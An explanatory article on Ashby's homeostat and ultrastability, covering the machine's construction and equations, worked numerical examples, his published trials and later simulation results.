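# Ashby's homeostat and ultrastability: adaptive goal-seeking without a represented goal

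## What was Ashby trying to explain?

The homeostat was an electromechanical machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) completed in 1948. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When the magnets swung too far from center, the machine kept changing its internal connections at random until the movements settled. Ashby called this property ultrastability. He built the machine to test the idea that animals' brains can adapt their behavior to their surroundings through ordinary physical cause and effect alone.

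Ashby's standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten and a fire. A kitten that meets an open fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or stalk it like a mouse. If the kitten is cold, it may also sit too far away to get warm. The grown cat settles where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low, and jumps away when a hot coal falls out. Ashby was trying to explain what had changed in the animal and why the change was for the better.

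Ashby thought natural selection could explain reflexes such as coughing, because it had eliminated the animals with bad ones. He distinguished reflexes from learned behaviour, though Di Paolo (2006) remarks that we would now probably speak of degrees of plasticity. The kitten's later behaviour cannot be inborn in the same way. Ashby put the number of human genes at about 50,000 and the number of neurons at 10,000,000,000, which leaves far too few genes to specify every connection. (Modern counts, with fewer genes and more neurons, widen the gap.) He gave even more weight to a simpler fact, that a trainer can teach a dog to salivate at the sound of a bell, or not to, whatever genes the dog has. Heredity must therefore supply a few general rules and leave the details to experience, much as the rules of chess leave open how any particular game will go.

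The second half of the problem is harder, because "better" has no meaning at the level of the parts. Ashby's example is an engine-driver with his hand on the throttle. If the signal is red, excitation from the retina must reach the muscles that close the throttle; if it is green, it must reach the muscles that open it. The neurons that do this have no conception of a signal, a train or an accident, yet the train runs safely. This can't be explained by two separate chains of nerve cells, each correct in itself, because the correct response changes when the driver crosses to the other side of the cab. Bending the elbow, which used to close the throttle, now opens it, so the same nerve impulse that was right before is now wrong. Correctness therefore depends on the relations between the parts, and nobody could build a self-adjusting brain by picking out correct neurons one at a time.

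Ashby also ruled out explaining an act by its later benefit, such as saying that the cat sits where it does because it will be comfortable there. He was trying to explain how behaviour that looks aimed at a benefit arises, so he could not take that aim for granted. He assumed instead that an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical state at that moment allows nothing else, and that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He knew that this fails at the scale of atoms, but supposed that the working units of the nervous system are large enough for the failure not to matter.

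Ashby had been working on the question since at least 1940, when he published "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" while a research pathologist at St Andrew's Hospital, Northampton. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro calls this the first paper to bring together the central concepts of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1947. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, and held that all of it may be considered to require negative feedback. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists further papers by Ashby on equilibrium, trial and error and the nervous system between 1945 and 1948. In 1947 Ashby became director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, where he finished the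 homeostat in March 1948, a year later than the date in Asaro's essay. He published *Design for a brain* in 1952 and a revised second edition in 1960. The two editions differ in their terms and in some of their arguments, and the definitions below come from the first.

### States, fields and parameters

Ashby defined a variable as anything that a pointer on a dial could show, and a system as a list of variables that an observer chooses from the endless number any real object has. The *state* of the system is the set of values those variables have at one instant. A swinging pendulum needs only two variables, the angle of the string from the vertical and the speed at which that angle is changing. One possible state is 0 degrees and 147 degrees per second, when the bob is passing through its lowest point. From that state, or any other, the pendulum can follow only one course, however it got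 there. Ashby called a system of this kind absolute, though the usual name is state-determined.

If we plot the pendulum's angle along one axis and its angular speed along the other, each state is a point and each swing traces a line. The system's *field* is the set of all such lines, from every possible starting state. Ashby advised readers who found the idea strange to substitute the phrase "typical way of behaving".

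The map holds good for one length of string only. Length is not among the two variables, but it determines how they move, and a quantity that stands outside the system in this way is a *parameter*. In Ashby's figures, a pendulum 40 centimetres long that passes its lowest point at 147 degrees per second has slowed to 129 when it reaches 14 degrees. Lengthen the string to 60 centimetres, and the same start leads instead through 21 degrees at 121 degrees per second. The reason is easy to write down. If *x* is the angle, *y* the angular speed, *L* the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then for small swings without friction

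*y*² + (*g*/*L*)*x*² = constant,

so that each line of the field is an ellipse, and a new value of *L* gives every ellipse a new shape.

A change in any parameter that affects a system changes its field. Conversely, if a system shows one fixed field and later shows another, some parameter must have changed in between. This answers part of the question about the kitten. A cat that has acquired a new typical way of behaving towards fires has a new field, so some parameter must have changed.

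### Feedback and stability

In *negative feedback*, the effects of a change act back to oppose it. In a gas thermostat, a rise in the temperature of the bath swells a capsule, which moves a lever that turns down a tap. Less gas flows, the flame shrinks, and the bath cools. If the thermostat is set to 37 °C and someone warms the bath to 40 °C, the temperature falls back, and an observer can predict that it will stay between, for instance, 36 and 40 °C. If the maker has fitted one component the wrong way round, the same disturbance grows each time it goes round the circuit. Nothing in the circuit then limits the temperature, and Ashby says that to find a limit we would have to bring in new topics, such as the melting point of the solder.

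Ashby's definition of *stability* comes from this contrast. A line of behaviour that starts inside a given region of the field is stable if it never leaves that region, and the field is stable within the region if every line in it is stable. A stable system can still be active, as a good thermostat is when it reacts vigorously to a small chill. Stability belongs to the whole system rather than to any component. Ashby counts six links in the thermostat's circuit, which starts and ends at temperature, and points out that even after a designer has fixed five of them, the sixth can determine whether the bath's temperature holds steady or runs away. Two stable systems can form an unstable whole when joined, and two unstable ones can form a stable whole. A thermostat put together at random has an even chance of working, and stability usually becomes harder to achieve as the number of variables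 and circuits grows.

The kitten and the fire also form a circuit. Heat on the skin affects the muscles, which move the animal and so change the heat on its skin. For this reason, "the system" in Ashby's argument nearly always means the animal together with its surroundings. He noted that most laboratory work deliberately removes the animal's effect on the stimulus. In Pavlov's experiments on conditioned reflexes, a stimulus may make the dog salivate, but the saliva has no effect on the stimulus. This is useful for analyzing a mechanism, but an animal living freely is not restricted in this way.

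### What counts as better

Ashby still had to define "better" without relying on anyone's opinion. He refused to define a well-adapted animal as one that responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean as the experimenter thinks it should. He turned instead to physiology and to *homeostasis*, the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the processes by which a body keeps its internal conditions steady, such as sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. Some bodily quantities matter far more than others. A man is unharmed if his hair is cut from four inches to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Quantities like blood pressure, which are closely tied to survival and to one another, are the *essential variables*. An animal's species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are.

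Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. His first example is the concentration of glucose in the blood, which should stay between about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues will starve, and about 0.18 per cent. If it falls below roughly 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver convert stored glycogen into glucose. A falling level also increases appetite, and eating supplies more glucose. When the level rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, which makes the liver remove glucose from the blood. The muscles and skin also remove some, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass the excess into the urine. Ashby counts five activities, all with the same final effect, and calls each adaptive because it helps to keep the animal alive.

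Ashby saw no break between processes like these and ordinary behaviour. A thirsty fish need only swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, but both keep the water content of their blood within bounds. An experienced cat regulates its skin temperature as the liver regulates glucose, and a kitten is unadapted simply because it does not yet do this. Ashby could therefore define adaptive behaviour as the behaviour of a stable system, where the region of stability is the set of states in which every essential variable lies within its limits.

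The definition is objective, but it gains its precision by narrowing the meaning of "adaptation". Ashby asked whether it made the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse the better adapted man. He admitted that the question is not easily answered, and replied that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He also left out behaviour that serves the survival of the species rather than the individual, such as a bird wearing itself out to feed its young. Cosma Shalizi, an admirer of Ashby's work, wrote in The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* that the definition is "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it gives a familiar word a private sense. The complaint is fair if the definition has to cover everything biologists call adaptation. The definition is enough for the kitten, because burns and chills are exactly the harms that the kitten learns to avoid.

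"Adaptation" has a second ambiguity, since it can mean either using a mechanism or acquiring one. A man who shivers when he steps into the cold is using a mechanism he already has. His remote ancestors lacked it, and the species acquired it through natural selection. Ashby found the same two processes in learning. A cat that moves back when the fire flares up is using a mechanism that it acquired as it grew up from a kitten. Feedback like a thermostat's explains how such a mechanism works once it exists, and engineers understood this kind of feedback well by the 1940s. It doesn't explain how the mechanism is acquired, because a thermostat works only if somebody has connected it the right way round.

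### A machine that changes its own field

Acquiring a mechanism means getting a new field, which requires a change of parameter. An experimenter can change the pendulum's parameter by lengthening the string, but nobody makes an equivalent change to the kitten. The quantities that change must therefore lie inside the system of animal and fire and obey its laws like everything else in it. Ashby concluded that they must be *step-functions* (which he renamed step-mechanisms in 1960), variables that stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value. For example, the resistance of an electric fuse stays low until the current reaches a certain number of amperes, and then becomes very high. Ashby called a state that causes such a jump a critical state.

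Between jumps, a step-function acts on the remaining variables exactly as a parameter does, and each of its values gives them a different field. There are as many fields as combinations of step-function values, so ten step-functions with two values each would give 1,024. An observer who could see only the other variables, which Ashby calls the main variables, would see the machine behave one way for a while and then another, with no visible cause. Ashby used this to settle an old dispute over whether living things are strictly determined or capable of spontaneous change. The main variables appear to change spontaneously when viewed on their own, even though the whole system, including its step-functions, has a single field and is fully determined.

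Having many alternative fields does not by itself produce adaptation. Most of the 1,024 might lead the animal straight into the fire, and jumping from one bad field to another is no improvement. Ashby still had to explain why the step-functions should end up at values that suit the animal when no part of it can tell good values from bad. He asked the same question about the bath: what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady?

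## How did the homeostat work?

Ashby's answer was to let failure trigger the change. Suppose a thermostat is wired the wrong way round, and a large enough error flips a switch that rewires the circuit. The switch replaces any arrangement that produces such an error and leaves the others in place, so no part has to recognise which arrangements are good.

The homeostat did this with swinging magnets instead of a bath of water. Ashby wrote in 1952 that he built it to test his reasoning in a way that did not depend on the reasoning itself. He made its four units from Royal Air Force bomb control units, and explained the parts to radio enthusiasts in a 1949 article for the Australian magazine Radio Science.

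### One unit

Each of the four units has a magnet on top, which hangs from a needle pivot in a sling of wire and can swing to either side. The machine's main variables are the four magnets' angles from their central positions. The rest of each unit either measures its magnet's angle or pushes on the magnet.

The homeostat measures the magnet's position using a trough of water in front of it. Electrodes hold the water at –2 volts at one end and –15 volts at the other, so the voltage changes gradually along the trough. One end of the wire sling dips into the water and picks up the voltage at that point. If the voltage changes evenly, the wire is at about –8.5 volts when the magnet is central. A swing to one side raises the wire's voltage, and a swing to the other lowers it.

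The wire leads to the grid of a triode valve, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a much larger current. A resistor supplies the valve with a constant current. When the magnet is central, the valve passes exactly this current and the output wire carries none. When the magnet swings one way, the valve passes more than the resistor supplies, and the output wire makes up the difference. When it swings the other way, the valve passes less, and the surplus flows along the output wire in the opposite direction. The strength of the output current is roughly proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position.

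Ashby gave two reasons for using valves in Radio Science. They add power, so a slight movement of a wire in water can drive magnets elsewhere, and they let one part act on another with very little effect in the reverse direction. He thought valves gave builders of artificial brains their first component comparable to a nerve cell.

Each unit sends its output to the other three. Each magnet is surrounded by four coils, three carrying the currents from the other units and the fourth carrying the unit's own output. Each current tends to turn the magnet one way or the other, and the total turning force is roughly proportional to the sum of the currents, with opposite directions counting as opposite signs.

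Each current passes through a commutator and a potentiometer before it reaches its coil. The commutator sets the current's direction, which determines whether a leftward swing in unit 4, for example, pushes unit 2's magnet left or right. The potentiometer sets what fraction of the current gets through. The four units have four coils each, making sixteen connections, and the two controls on each connection give thirty-two parameters.

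An operator can set all thirty-two settings by hand. When the power is on, the currents move the magnets, and the magnets' movements change the currents in turn. With some settings, the magnets come to the centre and stay there. If the operator pushes one aside, the others move as well, and their combined currents bring it back. With other settings, a small deviation grows as it passes around the circuits, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. Ashby called this a runaway. The thermostat has the same problem, but the homeostat has sixteen connections to set correctly.

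### The equation of motion

Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives Ashby's equation for the magnets in this form:

d²*xᵢ*/d*t*² = *h* Σₖ *aᵢₖxₖ* − *j* d*xᵢ*/d*t*

Here *xᵢ* is the deviation of magnet *i*, and the left-hand side is its acceleration. *aᵢₖ* is the setting of the connection from unit *k* to unit *i*. The commutator determines its sign and the potentiometer determines its size. The sum Σₖ multiplies each magnet's deviation by the setting of its connection to unit *i* and adds the results, including the unit's effect on itself. The constant *h* converts this sum into acceleration. In Ashby's derivation, *h* increases with the voltage difference across the trough and with the response of the valve, and decreases with the magnet's inertia. The last term is drag, which opposes the movement in proportion to its speed.

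Drag looks like a nuisance, but the machine needs it. If *j* were zero, the magnets could at best go on swinging for ever, because nothing would take energy out of a swing. With heavy drag, on the other hand, a magnet almost immediately reaches the speed at which drag balances the force on it. Its acceleration hardly matters then, and after a change in the unit of time the equation shrinks to

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = Σₖ *aᵢₖxₖ*.

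Ashby used this shorter form for most of his argument. In it, the magnets' four positions, without their speeds, are enough to determine what they do next. This is only approximately true of the real machine, and Ashby knew that it depended on how thick the liquid in the troughs was. The index of Ashby (1948), in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, lists the full equations and their approximations a few pages before the entry "Homeostat works". It later lists a method for investigating the machine's friction, followed by the question of how well its actual behaviour matched its settings.

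Anyone who has the equations and the connection values can calculate the homeostat's behaviour step by step without building it. Alan Turing made this point when he heard of Ashby's plan. He suggested that Ashby simulate the process on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer Turing had designed, but Ashby built the homeostat anyway.

### The second loop

With its hand controls, the homeostat is stable only if the operator chooses good settings. Ashby made it ultrastable by adding a way for the magnets to change the settings. A row of switches on the front panel reroutes each input from its hand controls to a uniselector, a rotating switch with 25 positions. Each position connects a different set of components, which determine the current's sign and strength in place of the commutator and potentiometer.

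Ashby took the values of these components from a published table of random numbers, so that he could not favour settings he expected to work. In his mathematical account they lie evenly between –1 and +1. Each of the four units has its own uniselector, which gives 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations, though he noted that not all are different.

A relay controls when a uniselector moves. The output current grows as the magnet swings outwards, and at a deviation of about 45 degrees it is strong enough to close the relay, which lets current into the coil that turns the uniselector. A separate device interrupts this current at regular intervals, so the uniselector advances one position at a time for as long as the magnet stays beyond the limit. When the magnet comes back within the limit, the relay opens and the uniselector stops where it is. According to Battle, Ashby suggested checking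 the essential variables about every 3 seconds.

This pause gives each new setting time to take effect. The magnet is far from the centre when the switch moves, and even a good setting takes time to pull it back. If the switch advanced too soon, the machine would discard good settings as well as bad ones.

The homeostat has two kinds of feedback. In the first, the magnets act on one another continuously through the coils. In the second, a magnet that moves too far changes the strength and direction of its unit's response to the others. Ashby included both kinds in his 1960 definition of an ultrastable system, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces. In that definition, one feedback runs between an environment and a "reacting part". The other works intermittently and much more slowly, running from the environment through certain continuous variables to the step-mechanisms,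 which change value only when those variables pass outside given limits.

Di Paolo draws the same arrangement with the essential variables in a separate box from the part that produces behaviour. In the homeostat, the position of one magnet is both part of the behaviour and the essential variable that must stay within limits, so the machine has no separate equivalent of blood glucose or skin temperature.

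The four units can also represent an animal and its surroundings. In the arrangement Ashby described in Radio Science, the operator controls two units by hand to represent an environment, while the other two use their uniselectors and represent a nervous system. The second pair then has to find settings that are stable in combination with the operator's choices. Ashby wrote that the machine "finds its own arrangement of feedbacks", and that the designer had merely provided plenty of variety. But the designer had also fixed the 45-degree limit and made the switches turn when a magnet passed it.

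### The principle of ultrastability

In 1952, Ashby defined an ultrastable system as one that is state-determined and contains so many step-functions that we can ignore that their number is finite. It follows that an ultrastable system selects among the fields of its main variables. It rejects every field that leads it to a critical state and keeps every field that does not.

If the current field carries the system to a critical state, a step-function jumps and the field changes. If the new field also leads to a critical state, it changes too. The process stops if and only if it reaches a field that does not lead to a critical state, because only a critical state triggers a jump. Ashby called such a field terminal.

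Put this way, the principle is close to a tautology, but it becomes useful when the critical states surround a region worth staying in. In the homeostat, they lie at 45 degrees on either side of each magnet's centre. On a graph of the magnets' positions, they enclose a square for two units, a cube for three, and a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, for all four. A field that keeps the state inside this boundary is stable in the sense Ashby had already defined, so the search tends to end in stability.

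Ashby showed this with a series of four diagrams for a system with two main variables. Each shows the same region, with critical states dotted around its edge, but a different field inside.

1. The system starts at a point X inside the region. The line from X leads to the edge, where it meets a critical state at Y. A step-function changes value, and a second field replaces the first.
2. The system is still at Y, because the jump has changed the field and left the main variables where they were. From Y the new line runs across to another critical state, Z, and a third field appears.
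3. This field contains a stable resting point, but the line from Z leads further out of the region. Another step-function changes.
4. In the fourth field, the line from Z leads inwards to a resting point. The system stops there, meets no more critical states, and keeps this field.

The third diagram shows that the process can reject a field that would have been good from another starting point, because it tests only the line that the system is on.

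The same narrowness can produce the opposite mistake. A field might have a single line that leads to rest, while every other line leaves the region. If the system were on that line, the search would stop, even though almost any push would then send the system out of the region. Ashby admitted that, for this reason, the link between terminal and stable fields did not strictly hold, and he gave two arguments that such cases would be uncommon in practice.

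His first argument is that if the system is equally likely to enter a field from any part of its boundary, the field's chance of surviving is the proportion of lines from the boundary that stay inside. If half of the available fields keep every line inside and the other half keep only one line in ten, the better fields are ten times as likely to survive their first test and will make up ten-elevenths of the fields that the system keeps.

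The second argument concerns what happens afterwards. Small disturbances continue to push the system about, and a fragile field will sooner or later let one of them carry the state to the boundary. Let *k* be the chance that a field survives one random disturbance, and let φ(*k*) describe how often the search ends in fields with that chance. After many disturbances, the share of each kind of field is proportional to

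φ(*k*)/(1 − *k*).

A field that survives 99 in 100 disturbances lasts for an average of 100 disturbances, while a field that survives half of them lasts for an average of two. If the search finds both equally often, the system will spend fifty times as long in the first as in the second. Disturbances therefore improve the result, because they remove fields that were stable only by luck.

Neither argument shows that any of the available fields is stable. If every combination led to a critical state, the switches would keep turning. The principle also doesn't limit how long the search may take, which matters far more with many magnets than with four.

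### Two units in numbers

An invented example with two units makes the process easier to follow. It simplifies the real machine by using the short equation, giving each magnet a steady tendency to return to the centre, and letting only one connection change by itself:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *a* *x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + *b* *x*₁

The first term on each right-hand side represents the magnet's own tendency to return. The number *a* is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and the operator sets it by hand. The number *b* is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and unit 2's uniselector sets it.

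A deviation in magnet 1 affects magnet 2 through *b* and comes back to magnet 1 through *a*, so stability depends on the product *ab*. The solutions are made up of terms that grow or shrink as e^(λ*t*), where

λ = −1 ± √(*ab*).

If *ab* is negative, the square root is imaginary, and the magnets swing back and forth less and less until they settle. If *ab* lies between 0 and 1, both values of λ are negative and the magnets return without swinging. If *ab* is greater than 1, one value of λ is positive and a deviation grows. If *ab* is exactly 1, displaced magnets can come to rest away from the centre. The pair is therefore stable, meaning that it returns to the centre, exactly when *ab* is less than 1.

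Let *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, so that *ab* = −2 and the pair is stable. The operator then reverses the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, so that *a* = −2 and *ab* = 2. The larger value of λ becomes −1 + √2, or about 0.41, and deviations double roughly every 1.7 units of time. If the operator pushes magnet 1 by 1 degree from the centre, magnet 2 passes 45 degrees after about 11.7 units.

At this point the relay closes and the uniselector supplies a new *b*. Suppose it draws *b* at random, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. Since *a* is −2, the condition *ab* < 1 becomes *b* > −½. The values from −½ to 1 cover three-quarters of the range, so three draws in four succeed. When a draw fails, the magnets run away again, magnet 2 passes the limit, and the uniselector makes another draw.

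Ashby gave a general formula for the average number of trials needed to reach a stable field. If each new field has the same probability *p* of being stable, and the trials are independent, the first trial succeeds with probability *p*, the second is the first success with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, and so on. The average is then 1/*p*. Here *p* is 3/4, so the average is 4/3 trials, and only one search in 64 needs more than three. The formula is an approximation for the real machine, because a uniselector steps through 25 fixed values in order.

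The machine may compensate for the operator's reversal of *a* by reversing *b*, but it doesn't have to. Any *b* between −½ and ½ is stable with either sign of *a*, so the search could end at −0.3, which has the same sign as before but a smaller magnitude. The machine stops at the first setting it tries that keeps the magnets inside the limits.

The example also depends on heavy drag. In the full equation with *h* = 1, the original settings of 2 and −1 are stable only if *j* is greater than √2. With less drag, each swing would go further than the last, and the uniselector would start to turn before the operator had reversed anything.

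### Determined, yet apparently spontaneous

The homeostat changes its connections at random only in the sense that Ashby chose the components at random. Once he had wired them in, each position of each uniselector had fixed values. By his count, eight variables determine everything the machine does: the positions of the four magnets and the four uniselectors. If the operator could restore all eight exactly, the machine would repeat the same movements and stop at the same settings.

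The count of eight leaves out a few variables. When drag is light, the speeds of the magnets also matter. Ashby noted some backlash in the relays, which open at a different deviation from the one at which they close, so it also matters whether a relay is already closed. The device that interrupts the current has its own rhythm. These additions also follow fixed laws, so the conclusion stands.

To show why the magnets still seem to change their behaviour spontaneously, Ashby pictured a system with two main variables, A and B, and one step-function, S, with two possible values. In a three-dimensional plot, the system's states lie on two parallel sheets, one for each value of S, and only one line leaves each point. The system follows a line on the lower sheet until it meets a critical state, then jumps to the upper sheet and follows a line there.

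An observer looking straight down would see the two sheets as one. A point on the lower sheet and the point directly above it would look like the same state of A and B, but different lines lead away from them. In the two-unit example, a push of 1 degree dies away under one value of *b* and ends in a runaway under another, even though the magnets start from the same positions.

Ashby also argued in the other direction, from changes in behaviour to a hidden step-function. He imagined a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and quickens it in every test the next morning. Because the results were consistent within each day, whatever changed overnight must have stayed constant during each set of tests, and so behaved as a step-function.

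Ashby defined a step-function by its behaviour, so he counted a group of variables as a step-function if it acted on the heart like one. His argument therefore holds even if the cause might be several quantities that change gradually and happen to produce this effect together. But it shows only that something in the system acts like a switch, without showing what that thing is made of.

### An autopilot wired backwards

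Ashby explained the name "ultrastable" by comparing the homeostat with an automatic pilot. To keep an aeroplane level, an autopilot must move the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, so that a roll to the right produces a roll back to the left. If the engineer connects it properly, the aeroplane always returns to level, even in rough air. The homeostat, with a gyroscope to detect the roll, could in principle do the same job, though Ashby admitted it was not well suited to it.

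If the engineer connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot responds to a small roll to the right by rolling the aeroplane further right until it crashes. The homeostat starts the same way, but as the roll increases, it reaches the critical states and its step-functions start to change. At the first suitable value, the homeostat opposes the roll, levels the aeroplane, and from then on corrects disturbances as a properly connected autopilot would. Ashby kept the comparison in the 1960 edition, as the text on Principia Cybernetica Web shows.

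An ordinary stable system keeps its variables steady under one arrangement of its connections. An ultrastable system can also replace that arrangement, which is why Ashby called its stability "of an order higher". This distinction applies only to the main variables, because the homeostat as a whole has one permanent field, as the autopilot does.

The comparison also bears on how a limited number of genes could specify a stable system. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly. Ashby calculated that an ultrastable system of any size needs only about six items of specification. The animal and its environment must together form a state-determined system, which must be active and have essential variables and step-functions. The critical states of the step-functions must all be of a similar kind and bear the right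 relation to the limits of the essential variables. Heredity could supply these few rules and repeat the same parts many times. With so little specified beforehand, the system has to find stability by trial.

Ashby concluded that an engineer could safely connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random. This is true only if the last of his six conditions holds by a wide margin. The critical states must lie well inside the limits the aeroplane can survive, because the roll will keep increasing while the machine tries one bad setting after another.

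## What did it do when it was tested?

Ashby tested the homeostat mostly by disrupting it when it was already stable. In most of the records he published in 1952, the operator reverses a connection or adds some complication, the magnets become unstable, and the uniselectors turn until the magnets settle again. Each record is a tracing that runs from left to right. One line shows a magnet's side-to-side swings as up-and-down movements, and a line below it has a short cross-stroke wherever the uniselector moved to a new position. The operator also occasionally pushed a magnet aside to see whether the machine would bring it back.

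### Reversed connections

In the simplest trial, Ashby connected a single unit so that its output acted on its own magnet through the uniselector. The short form of the equation is d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, where *x* is the magnet's deviation and *a* is the strength and sign of the feedback. A deviation dies away if *a* is negative and grows if *a* is positive, so only the sign of *a* matters for stability.

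The unit was stable at first. The operator reversed the polarity of the connection between output and input, and the magnet moved past its limit. The uniselector moved once, and the new value brought the magnet back to the centre. When the operator reversed the polarity again, that value no longer kept the magnet stable. The uniselector went through three positions that left the magnet unstable and stopped at the fourth.

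If half of the positions give the right sign, a search takes two trials on average, and one search in eight takes more than three. Chance would therefore produce about the same results as those observed, where one search succeeded on the first trial and another on the fourth.

With two units, the operator set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and unit 1's uniselector set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, when magnet 2 moved up on the tracing, magnet 1 moved up too, and the pair was stable. When the operator reversed the hand-set connection, both magnets passed their limits, and the uniselector's first new position made the pair stable again. Now when magnet 2 moved up, magnet 1 moved down. The uniselector had reversed its own connection, which compensated for the operator's reversal. When the operator repeated the procedure, the machine went through three changes of setting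 and again ended with a compensating reversal.

Ashby compared this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to find it down the left fork of another. The outcomes are similar, but the uniselector had no information about what the operator had changed.

Ashby then joined three units in a ring, so that unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. A disturbance that travels round such a ring opposes the original movement only if the product of the three connections' signs is negative. Ashby fixed the connection from 3 to 1 as negative. A uniselector controlled the connection from 1 to 2, the operator controlled the one from 2 to 3, and both were positive at the start. When the operator pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed it down, and magnet 3 then forced magnet 1 back up.

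The operator reversed the connection from 2 to 3. This made the product of the three connections positive, so every movement reinforced itself, and the magnets moved further and further until the uniselector reached a setting that restored stability. When magnet 1 was pushed again, magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction to magnet 1, and magnet 3 in the opposite direction to magnet 2. All three connections were now negative, so their product was negative again. The machine had compensated for the reversal between units 2 and 3, which only the operator could change, by changing the connection between units 1 and 2.

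### A glass fibre, a trainer and a changing environment

After finishing the machine, Ashby tested it with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test, he started with three connected units that were stable, then joined the two front magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. The fibre made the units unstable, the settings changed, and the machine reached a new stable field in which it corrected a push from the operator. When the operator gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

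The new settings had worked only with the fibre in place. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one magnet on its own would move away from the centre at a rate of 0.3 times its deviation, and the other would return at 0.8 times its deviation. If a fibre joins them and the drag on each is the same, they share one deviation, which shrinks at a rate of 0.25 times its size. Without the fibre, the first magnet keeps moving away from the centre.

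Ashby wrote that the settings "took notice of" the constraint, and the quotation marks are his. He explained that, by the principle of ultrastability, the settings have to suit everything that affects the magnets, whether or not anyone has listed it. This trial gives better evidence than the reversals do that Ashby had not supplied the answer himself, because he could hardly have prepared the machine for a fibre he had not yet thought of.

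In another trial, Ashby himself took the part of an animal trainer, again using three units. He pushed magnet 1, and if magnet 2 did not move in the opposite direction, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position. On the first push, magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, so he forced magnet 3 past its limit and the step-functions changed. On the second push, magnet 2 again moved the same way, and he repeated the punishment. On the third push, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again on the fourth and fifth.

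The rule made Ashby part of the circuit. As long as he followed it, his actions depended on the magnets' movements as strictly as those movements depended on the currents, and a simple device could have replaced him. He concluded that "punishment" was another name for instability. Under the trainer's rule, any setting that gave the forbidden response led to a critical state, and the machine discarded it like any other unstable setting. The machine did not need unusual luck to learn the required response. If half of the available settings give that response, correcting a wrong first response takes two punishments on average, which is how many Ashby gave. He claimed only that the machine showed rudimentary learning.

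In the last of these demonstrations, Ashby alternated the homeostat between two environments. He let uniselectors control some of the connections, controlled the others himself, and reversed one commutator from time to time to switch environments. He had predicted that the search could end only at a setting that was stable in both commutator positions, because a setting stable in only one would not survive the next reversal. In the tracing, the first reversal set off a search, and the second uniselector position happened to suit both environments. Three further reversals caused no more uniselector changes. The magnets responded to a push slightly differently in the two environments, which showed that the commutator was still affecting them.

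A setting that suits two environments is harder to find than one that suits only one. In the earlier two-unit example, *b* had to be greater than −½ when *a* was −2. If the operator keeps switching *a* between −2 and 2, *b* must also be less than ½, and the share of suitable values falls from three-quarters to a half. Ashby gave the example of a cat that has to catch both mice, which run towards corners, and birds, which fly upwards. He thought one way of behaving could sometimes suit two environments, as a snake's way of moving works in both undergrowth and water.

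Ashby admitted in the 1952 edition that he had arranged these trials so that every action was continuous, and that the machine usually could not adapt to sudden jumps. He imagined a homeostat connected to a relay that does nothing until the magnets reach one particular state, then releases a powerful spring that drags them away from the centre. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing goes wrong until it gets there. Ashby did not count this against his theory, because he wanted to copy the living brain, including its weaknesses. He pointed out that traps work because animals fail in the same way.

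### How often does it succeed?

Ashby's records show that a real machine, with friction, imperfect relays and components chosen at random, behaved as his reasoning had predicted, but not how often it did so. He called the single-unit tracing typical, but he did not report how many runs he had made, how many had failed, or how long the longest search had taken. Every search in these tracings succeeds, and the first five demonstrations used at most three of the four units. The tracings establish that such a search can work, but a machine that succeeded half the time could have produced the same set.

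Later simulations provide some of the missing figures, though each changed the machine. Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, wrote a FORTRAN program for an IBM 1410 computer that solved the short form of the equations for up to ten units. When a unit passed its limit, the program drew new connection values for it from the whole numbers between −9 and 9, instead of moving a switch through 25 fixed positions. It left each unit's effect on itself unchanged.

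The program also tested for stability differently from Ashby's machine, using the Hurwitz test, an algebraic method for determining whether every possible deviation will die away. It therefore could not settle on a setting that was stable only by luck, as Ashby's machine could. It stopped after a fixed number of changes if it had not found a stable setting.

Capehart ran two of Ashby's trials with different numbers of units. In the trial with alternating environments, the program reversed the sign of one unit's effect on itself. In the training trial, it drove a third variable past its limit whenever the second moved in the same direction as the first.

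| Trial | Units | Runs | Runs that adapted | Average changes of setting in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating environments | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Alternating environments | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.17 |
| Alternating environments | 7 | 5 | 2 | about 20 |
| Training | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2.83 |
| Training | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Training | 10 | 9 | 0 | none adapted |

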